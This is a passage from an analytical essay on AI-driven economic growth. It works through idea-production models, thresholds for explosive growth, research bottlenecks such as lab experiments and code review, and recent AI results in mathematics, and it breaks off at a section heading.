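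But the example is also a reason not to simply add up weak researchers. If a problem is beyond a model, a million copies may all fail at it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Millions of such workers could do a great deal of research, but we can't conclude from their number alone that they could replace the people who now direct it. Once a model matches a first-rate researcher, copying becomes far more valuable, because the supply of first-rate researchers would then depend on chips too.

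### AI as a tool for human researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* that AI alone may not raise the growth of ideas indefinitely. Their three models differ in how AI helps.

In the model closest to the argument so far, AI multiplies the effort of human researchers. General technology A and AI knowledge S each have an idea production function, and each makes research on the other more productive:

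growth rate of A = (S × R₁)^λ A^(−β₁)

growth rate of S = (A × R₂)^λ S^(−β₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8, β₁ at 3.1 (an estimate for the whole economy) and β₂ at 0.4 (an estimate for the semiconductor industry). If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, then in the long run general technology grows by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. Without AI, general technology would grow by only about 0.26% a year with the same researchers. AI raises long-run growth sixfold, but the growth rate stays constant and still depends on the number of people.

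Almeida and colleagues report growth of −1.6% and −5.2% when the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year. These rates can't be right, because the right side of each equation is a product of positive numbers. Knowledge would stop growing, as in Jones's Empty Planet result, but it would not shrink.

In the simulations, growth accelerates without limit only when research gets easier as knowledge accumulates, either in AI alone or in both fields. But the model's stability condition allows acceleration in more cases. Growth settles down if β₁ × β₂ is greater than λ², and here the product is 1.24 and λ² is 0.64. If β₂ is instead 0.2, the value that fits Moore's Law, the product is 0.62, and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find in both fields. The conclusion therefore depends on which semiconductor estimate applies to AI.

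In another model, AI raises λ by ruling out dead ends before people pursue them. Growth then keeps rising if the number of researchers grows, and eventually collapses if that number falls. In the remaining model, AI helps researchers draw on old knowledge, which lowers β. The growth of ideas can surge for a time, but general technology and AI knowledge eventually grow at the same rate, which again depends on population.

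In all three models, every equation includes human researchers, and a company cannot run more researchers by buying more chips. The models show that the population limit can persist when AI makes people more productive without replacing them. Almeida and colleagues chose this case because, in January 2024, they regarded AI that could do all human work as science fiction.

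## When does automated research make growth accelerate?

When software does research, better software means more research, which produces better software. This loop can accelerate, settle at a steady pace or slow down, depending on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good gave no equation for this explosion. His argument establishes that each machine can build a better successor, but not how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to build.

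Good did answer an objection about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He offered no evidence that doubling the spending would bring such a large gain.

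The simplest equation for self-improvement is

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where S is how good the software is. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β). Suppose that the first doubling of S takes a year.

If β is 0, every later doubling also takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 75 years. If β is −0.5, each takes only 0.71 times as long as the one before. The second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and the infinite series of doublings fits into 3.4 years, which is a growth explosion.

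In this equation, β is a net figure that already includes the software's growing ability to do research. To separate the two effects, let β_S be the idea difficulty of software research with a constant research staff. If software does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort rises in proportion to S. With λ (the exponent for duplicated work) at 1, the growth rate is S × S^(−β_S), so the net β is β_S − 1. Progress would slow down for any β_S above 0 without self-improvement, but with it, progress slows down only if β_S is above 1 and explodes only if β_S is below 1. Self-improvement therefore makes an explosion easier, but Good's conclusion also requires β_S to be below 1, which the argument doesn't establish.

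### Automating research one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put automation into the idea production function. They treat research as a large number of tasks, such as finding data, ordering supplies, solving equations and running experiments. Machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(machine work, human work)

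The function F combines the two kinds of work with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so every task is essential. Aghion and colleagues have good reason to assume this, because if σ were above 1, research could proceed without people, and accumulating machines would cause a growth explosion under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation.

Suppose machines take over half of the tasks and then automation stops. There are now twice as many researchers for each remaining task, so discovery speeds up. But machines keep getting more plentiful while researchers do not, and the human tasks soon limit how fast discovery can go. Technology ends up at a higher level than it otherwise would have, but if β is above 0, its long-run growth rate does not change.

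Automation that continues has a larger effect. If machines take over 3% of the remaining human tasks every year, a constant research staff concentrates on fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially. With σ at 0.5, that effort grows by 6% a year, and with β at 3.1, technology grows by about 1.9% a year without population growth. Automation can therefore replace population growth even when people remain essential. But growth is steady, not accelerating, and people would still do about 5% of the tasks after a century.

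With full automation, the human limit disappears, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = K × A^(1−β)

where K is the stock of machines. If people still make all the goods, the loop between ideas, output and machines produces a growth explosion when β is below 1. The β of about 3 that fits the US economy is well above that. Full automation of research is therefore not sufficient for an explosion, any more than self-improvement is.

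Aghion and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which machines make all the goods and technology keeps improving at a fixed rate g. Output then grows at rate

g + sA − δ

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, A is now the output from each unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If the economy invests 25% of its output, has capital worth three years of output and loses 5% of it a year, then a g of 1% gives growth of 4.3%. Once technology has doubled, after 70 years, growth is 12.7%, and after another 70 years it is 29%. Growth accelerates without limit but is finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, and they call infinite output in finite time Type II.

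### When partial automation is enough

If σ is exactly 1, partial automation can also cause an explosion. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, in which a 1% increase in machine work always raises output by the same percentage, however plentiful machines already are. Let a be the fraction of production tasks that machines do and f_A the fraction of research tasks. Written in the symbols used here, the condition of Aghion and colleagues is

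γ = 1/(1−a) × f_A/β > 1

A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and the stock of machines by 1/(1−a) per cent, and a 1% larger stock of machines eventually raises technology by f_A/β per cent. A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of γ per cent, where γ is the product of 1/(1−a) and f_A/β. If γ is above 1, each trip around this loop adds more than the one before.

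When half of the tasks in both production and research are automated, γ is 2 if β is 0.5, and growth explodes. If β is 3.1, γ is only 0.32.

This condition is correct, but its published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then produced a shorter proof, which describes γ as the gain of the loop, in the sense engineers use for an amplifier.

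Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach an equivalent condition for an economy in which money can buy all the research it needs:

1/β + a > 1

Their value for 1/β is 0.32, so machines have to do at least 68% of the work of production. Machines and other capital now earn about 40% of income. AI would therefore have to take over nearly half of what people still do in production, in addition to all research. If AI did all the research and nothing else changed, γ would be 0.54. The long-run growth rate of technology would be about 2.2 times as high as before but would still depend on population growth.

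### Four sectors that help each other

These models have one stock of ideas and one kind of machine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the technologies that make AI itself cheaper separately. In its model economy, one sector produces goods and services, and three others do research, one each on AI software, computer chips, and all other technology.

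The AI workforce is the number of chips times the work each chip does, and it can grow in three ways. Better software raises the work per chip. Better chip technology gives more computing power per dollar. Higher output pays for more chips, as long as the economy keeps spending the same share of its income on them. The growth rate of the AI workforce is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and output.

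The condition for a growth explosion is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip (hardware) research and f_A in general research. β_S, β_H and β_A are the idea difficulties of the three research fields. α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share.

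Each term is the contribution of one sector when the AI workforce grows by 1%. If AI does a fifth of software research, a 1% larger AI workforce means 0.2% more research effort, and software eventually improves by 0.2%/β_S. The same reasoning gives the chip term. In production, the extra AI work raises output by f_Y per cent once investment has caught up. In general research, it raises total factor productivity by f_A/β_A per cent, and investing the extra output turns that into an output gain of f_A/((1−α)β_A) per cent. This last term is Aghion and colleagues' γ.

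The four contributions add up to the percentage by which the AI workforce grows in the next round. If the total is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last, and this can happen even if no single sector would produce accelerating growth by itself. If the total is less than 1%, the rounds shrink and growth settles at a steady rate that may still be much higher than before.

### How much automation would it take?

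For β_H and β_A, Davidson and colleagues use 0.2 and 3.1, which come from the record of chips and of the whole US economy described earlier. They put β_S at about 1 and labour's share at about 0.6. If AI does the same share f of tasks in all four sectors, the condition becomes

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) > 1

so the threshold is 1/7.54, or about 13%. The table shows how much each sector contributes in this case and in some others.

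| Tasks that AI does | Production | Software research | Chip research | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% in software and chip research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% in chip research only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in general research only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

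Two-thirds of the total in the first row comes from chip research, because chips improved so quickly for each increase in research effort. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. With the values above, the ratio is five, and it is nearly ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

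The low threshold therefore depends mainly on the chip figure. If β_H were 0.4, the semiconductor estimate that Almeida and colleagues used, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 20%. If it were 1, the threshold would be 28%. The threshold also depends on how much of chip research AI can replace, since that research uses expensive equipment as well as thought. In an earlier research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs. That would cut the chip term from 5f to 3f and raise the threshold to 18%. They also make other adjustments, some of which would lower the threshold.

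None of these changes makes the threshold very high, which seems to be the more robust finding. In earlier models, growth accelerated only if AI took over nearly all research and much of production. If AI can also improve the chips and software it runs on, it has to take over a much smaller share, even with fairly pessimistic values for chips.

Automation below the threshold also raises growth, and the effect gets larger as automation approaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. At that level, the sum is 0.6, so each round of the loop is 60% as large as the one before.

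### A singularity in six years

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the timing also depends on how fast everything is growing at the start. Davidson and colleagues therefore run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

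In the last row of the table, software contributes 1.00, exactly the borderline value. A later section considers whether software could accelerate by itself. The other sectors contribute the remaining 0.33, three-quarters of it from chip research. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99, and the same amount of automation would not cause an explosion. The evidence for β_S is too weak to rule out a value of 1.5.

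The simulation is quick partly because AI software already improves fast. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. They say an economy that starts slowly and barely passes the threshold could take many decades to explode. In the equation for S, a β of −0.01 still gives an explosion, but each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, S reaches infinity after 145 years. If it takes 35 years, as it would for an economy growing by 2% a year, S reaches infinity after about 5,000 years.

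Davidson and colleagues also assume Cobb–Douglas substitution between tasks, so more AI work always raises output, even when human work is scarce. Under this assumption, when AI does only 5% of production, doubling the AI workforce raises output by about 5%, even after investment and general research have fully responded. A tenfold rise in output takes about ten trillion times as much AI work, and a thousandfold rise takes 10^39 times as much. Output in the simulation can become infinite only because the AI workforce grows far beyond anything real chips could run. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence about how soon AI progress might run away than about how soon economic growth would.

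If tasks are harder to substitute, human work becomes a bottleneck, although Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation can still produce an explosion. The next section examines that result. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

The condition also assumes that each β is constant, but the real values could change once AI does the research. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find, and AI would affect them differently. The first is that as knowledge accumulates, human researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature than any person might avoid this burden, which would lower β. The second is that researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, which AI would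 not change. The historical estimates combine both effects, so we can't use them to determine what β would be for AI.

### What infinite output means in a finite world

In some growth models, output becomes infinite on a certain date because growth accelerates and nothing in the equations stops it. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date is best read as one by which some limit outside the equations must have slowed growth.

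In the example with β at −0.5, the first doubling takes a year, but the twentieth takes 12 hours. Software might conceivably improve that fast, but nobody could double the world's factories in 12 hours, so the equation stops describing anything physical well before its final date.

The 1960 formula for world population has now been through the same test in practice. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) compares its predictions with the record. When Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the formula, the population was doubling about every 30 years. They calculated that the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. The formula predicted the population well until the 1990s, even though the growth rate had peaked decades earlier. It predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, but the population was still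 finite on that date.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) says his larger point was that social, biological or ecological limits would bring population under control. The earlier acceleration may have been real even though the formula eventually failed, but the formula's good fit over two thousand years did not show when the acceleration would end. An explosion condition for AI has the same weakness.

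Some limits come from physics. Carnot's theorem, for example, caps the share of heat that a power plant can turn into electricity, no matter how well it is designed. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose intelligence becomes infinite while physical work remains essential to production. Output then becomes infinite only if the AI can also improve physical work without limit. If physical productivity has a ceiling, greater intelligence raises output for a time and then stops raising it.

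Limits may also appear gradually, as a rising β. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the returns to research to fall as a technology approaches its physical limits, so that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve. They note that some experts think the current approach to making chips is already near its limits. Since chip research contributes most to the 13% threshold, a higher β would matter more there than in any other field.

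Growth could also accelerate for a long time without becoming infinite at a finite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) distinguishes this path from one that does reach infinity in finite time, and proposes tests that use data on electric power, data bandwidth and AI benchmark scores. This seems a sensible way to look for an explosion, because a real one would have to show up in physical inputs as well as in a fitted curve. But the two paths can look much alike in their early stages.

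For most practical purposes, the distinction matters less than how fast growth becomes and how long it lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous maximum, about ten times the usual growth rate. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, computing hardware worth about $15,000 could do the work of one average US worker. An economy that invested at least 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year without new ideas, by expanding its human and AI workforce and the equipment for it. The growth rate would be constant rather than accelerating. It also depends on AI that can replace workers throughout the economy, a much stronger requirement than automating 13% of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread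 automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and caution against high confidence in that estimate.

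## What if some research tasks still need people, experiments or time?

The simulation in which growth explodes within six years assumes that AI can always make up for scarce human work, at least partly, by doing more of its own tasks. That assumption doesn't hold for much of research. A laboratory that analyses its data a thousand times faster still has to wait for its cells to grow. Growing the cells is a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits overall progress.

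### The ceiling on research output

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, a team seeking the most research for its money will use σ per cent less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra work on one alone is useless. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps, but every task remains essential.

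Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a ceiling on research output for this case. The paper is about AI research, but the algebra holds for any field. Suppose L researchers spread their time evenly over a large number of tasks, and r is the amount of work done on each task. Research output is then

R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and R is the harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values.

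Now let AI take over a share α of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of each. Because the inner exponent is negative, these tasks add nothing to the average. All the researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1−α) of their work. The formula becomes

R = ((1−α) × (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Even unlimited AI work therefore raises research output only by a finite multiple. The table gives that multiple for several values of σ, with α measured by the share of researchers' time that the tasks used to take.

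| σ | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

Getting close to the ceiling takes a very large AI workforce. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, an AI workforce 81 times the size of the human workforce raises output 50-fold, and one 729 times the size raises it 90-fold.

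A permanent 100-fold rise in research effort eventually makes technology only about 4.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, if λ (the exponent for duplicated work) is 1 and β (idea difficulty) is 3.1.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well. Models of AI and growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67, based partly on how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Estimates of how easily computing power replaces AI researchers range from not at all to very easily. Tadepalli uses 0.61 but allows values from 0 to 0.83. At 90% automation, the ceiling is 10-fold at the bottom of that range and about 760,000-fold at the top, where it would hardly matter.

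### What infinite intelligence would buy

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI became infinitely productive at some of the laboratory's tasks, with σ at 0.5. (Charles Jones, whose growth models appear in earlier sections, is a different economist.) About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, materials and buildings.

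If AI became infinitely good at everything that machines already do in research, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. If it became infinitely good at only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the speed-up would be 1.44-fold. If it took over all of the mach tasks and a quarter of what human researchers do, progress would speed up 4-fold, rising to 225-fold if it took over 90% of what they do.

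These figures follow from the same formula as the ceiling, with 1−α as the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI cannot do. In the 225-fold case, that share is a tenth of two-thirds, or 6.7%. But this case assumes that AI makes all the equipment and materials infinitely productive. If AI cannot make half of that spending more productive, the share rises to 23% and the limit falls to about 18-fold. Once AI does most of the thinking, equipment and materials limit progress more than the remaining human work does.

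Benjamin Jones concludes that the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI can't speed up research tenfold until it takes over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60%, a tenfold speed-up requires the tasks machines do to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they only have to become about ten times as productive.

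The value of 0.5 for σ comes from an earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how the abilities of different team members combine, so its result may not apply to people and machines. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

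This argument rules out a σ well above 1, but it is weaker evidence for any exact value below 1. That is because arithmetic was only a small part of economists' work, and speeding up a small part, even without limit, doesn't achieve much at any σ below 1.

### How long the slow steps take

Benjamin Jones lists many steps that thinking alone cannot complete. An economist who wants to use confidential US census data needs approval for the project, access to a secure data centre and a review of the results before publication. A team developing a cancer drug has to test compounds in cells, then in animals, then in people.

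Biology sets the pace of many laboratory experiments. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. A mouse takes about three months to go from conception to being able to breed, and the standard rodent test for whether a drug causes cancer lasts two years. A clinical trial that measures patients' survival after five years takes at least that long. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but even in an emergency, testing lasted until that December.

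Large instruments can take even longer. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, sent the first beam around it in 2008 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

Choosing questions and checking answers need no such equipment but can still be slow. Choosing a question usually means persuading someone to pay for the work, and applicants to the US National Institutes of Health typically wait at least eight months for a grant. Checking took years for a proof the mathematician Thomas Hales announced in 1998, which showed that the familiar way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. In the end, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was right. In 2014, Hales and his collaborators finished a version that a computer could check in full.

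These waiting times make the ceiling lower than the formula gives. The formula assumes that when AI takes over some tasks, the researchers who did them can speed up the rest. At 90% automation, ten times as many people work on each remaining task. Ten times as many doctors can run more trials, but they can't make the patients in a trial respond sooner. If the extra people don't help at all, the ceiling falls from 100-fold to 10-fold for σ = 0.5, and from 27-fold to 2.7-fold for σ = 0.3.

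AI can increase the number of results per year without much reducing the time each result takes. If a project spends seven of its ten years in trials, an AI that does everything else instantly makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. A laboratory could still run many such projects at once, which helps when the projects are independent but not when each one needs the results of the last.

### Where the queues form

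When AI speeds up one step, work piles up at the next step that people still do. Software development is a good place to look for this because programmers' tools record each stage of the work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

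We would expect this if people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, lower than the value Benjamin Jones uses.

A queue may not explain the whole gap, though. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and some releases contain more improvements than others. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of these apps in their first three months did not. We can't tell from the data whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

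Security research has a more visible backlog. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

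The next backlog is with the maintainers, who have to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November, the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15, or more than 200 new findings a day and one recorded fix about every four days.

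The 217 figure makes the queue look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, says maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, though the ledger lists only 217 of those as fixed. Patches also take time, and VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. But even by the higher count, about seven-eighths of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported remained unpatched.

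In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request vulnerability reports and check them themselves. It has sent them almost 5,000 unchecked reports, which shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tallied, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting assessment.

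The queue seems to be shorter where one organisation both finds and fixes the flaws. According to Anthropic, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Careful checking before reporting also helps. KIberblick's small AI search for flaws verifies every finding first, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. But verification takes time, which limits how many flaws the project can report.

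Papers are piling up too. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, capped submissions. A cap saves moderators time, but it doesn't speed up the work of checking which papers are right, and it can delay good papers along with bad ones.

### The race to automate what remains

The ceiling rises whenever AI takes over another task. Davidson and colleagues base their reply on this, finding that bottlenecks do not prevent a growth explosion if automation advances fast enough.

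The formula for the ceiling shows what "fast enough" means. Suppose the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by m per cent a year. The ceiling then rises by about m/(1−σ) per cent a year. If there is enough AI work to keep research close to the ceiling, and the number of human researchers is constant, the growth rate of technology g rises as long as

λ × m/(1−σ) > β × g

The left side is how fast automation speeds up discovery, and the right side is how fast harder ideas slow it down. In the previous section's example, machines take over 3% of the remaining human tasks every year. With σ at 0.5, λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the two sides become equal when technology grows about 1.9% a year, and growth stops accelerating. Halving the human share every five years would raise the steady rate to about 9%.

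For growth to keep accelerating, automation has to speed up as well. Tadepalli assumes that better technology brings this about, with each 1% improvement shrinking the human share by μ per cent. Then m equals μ × g, and g cancels out of the condition:

λμ/(1−σ) > β

With the same values as before, μ has to be above 1.55, so each doubling of technology must automate about two-thirds of the research work that people still do. If β is 1, a plausible value for AI software, automating 29% of that work is enough. AI also has to get more work out of its chips as it takes on more tasks, or the same computing power will be spread more and more thinly.

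Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is taking over tasks in AI research. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that the human share falls by more than 90% a year, leaving people with less than 1% of today's work after two years.

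That seems too fast for real research. The calculation uses 96 test tasks, assumes that only length makes a task hard, and counts a task as automated when AI succeeds half the time. It also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. The estimate suggests that the thinking part of AI research could be automated quickly, but we can infer little from it about steps that need equipment or waiting.

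Progress has been slower in software, where new tools loosen the bottleneck but have so far done so much more slowly than they increase the amount of code. According to Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by another 20%. These two gains account for nearly all of the 30% total, so agents that work alone had added little to releases by early 2026, even though they added many commits.

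The reply from Davidson and colleagues also requires that every weak link is eventually automated. If 5% of research can never be automated, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 400 times today's research output. Growth could accelerate for years before slowing as research output approached that ceiling, and with β at 3.1, technology would end up about seven times as advanced as otherwise. Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated, which delays the largest gains.

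### Can AI design research with fewer slow steps?

The models take the list of research tasks as given, but researchers can change it. They may be able to replace an experiment with a calculation, have robots run it, or run several stages at once.

Simulation can work well when scientists know the underlying laws and have plenty of measurements to test it against. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and has since relied on computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether its weapons still work. But it had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, and it was maintaining old designs more than creating new ones. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which can take months or years to determine in a laboratory. Benjamin Jones points out that speeding up this one task enormously has not by itself made drug development much faster,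 because drugs still have to go through the later tests.

Robots can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they can run about four times as many experiments, even without faster or additional machines. This helps when researchers need to test thousands of candidates, but it does not shorten an experiment whose length depends on how fast something grows or decays.

Running experiments in parallel saves time only if researchers can plan them in advance. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. To be sure of finishing in one round, the laboratory would have to run all 1,023 experiments it might need. If an AI predicts each outcome correctly 90% of the time, the laboratory could instead run only the ten experiments on the most likely path, and they would be the right ones 39% of the time. Better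 predictions can therefore replace some of the waiting, but they help less when the chain of experiments is longer or the results are more surprising.

The best evidence that trials can be much faster comes from the pandemic, when AI played little part in speeding them up. Moderna began its large final trial in July 2020, while researchers were still following volunteers from the first one. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments at once in a network of hospitals, comparing them all with one group of patients on usual care. It started in March 2020 and by June had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. These trials were quick partly because governments paid for them, regulators gave them priority and so many people were ill that results came in fast. A trial for a rare or slow disease would lack at least that last advantage.

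So far there is little evidence that AI shortens whole research projects by redesigning them. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe its usefulness as uneven, with strong tools for design, such as AlphaFold, and subtler ones for generating questions. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics. If weak links are holding AI back, its discoveries should come first in fields that need no experiments and where a computer can check the answer.

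## What has AI discovered in mathematics and computer science?

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, fields where research needs no experiments. These solutions are the strongest evidence so far that AI can produce new knowledge.

### From scored candidates to whole proofs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes, the scoring program tests the results, and the best candidates become the starting points for further changes. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with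 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the standard method from 1969.

AlphaEvolve's search works when a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher score. A half-finished proof has no obvious score, so AlphaEvolve could improve on the best known results but could not settle most of the questions mathematicians ask.

The first announcements about such questions were unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI said a model had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist of the same surname) pointed out that it had only found solutions already in print. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that in May 2026 Bloom helped verify an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946.

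In between, mathematicians set a test called First Proof, made up of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an OpenAI model probably solved at least five within the week it was given. OpenAI had first counted six, and it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

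Lean, a programming language for proofs, is one way around that difficulty. It checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier results, so nobody has to judge whether an argument looks convincing. In August 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solutions to ten open problems, some decades old. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten cost about $2,000 in computation. People then wrote the papers with the same model, which also translated each argument into Lean.

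### Four thousand problems

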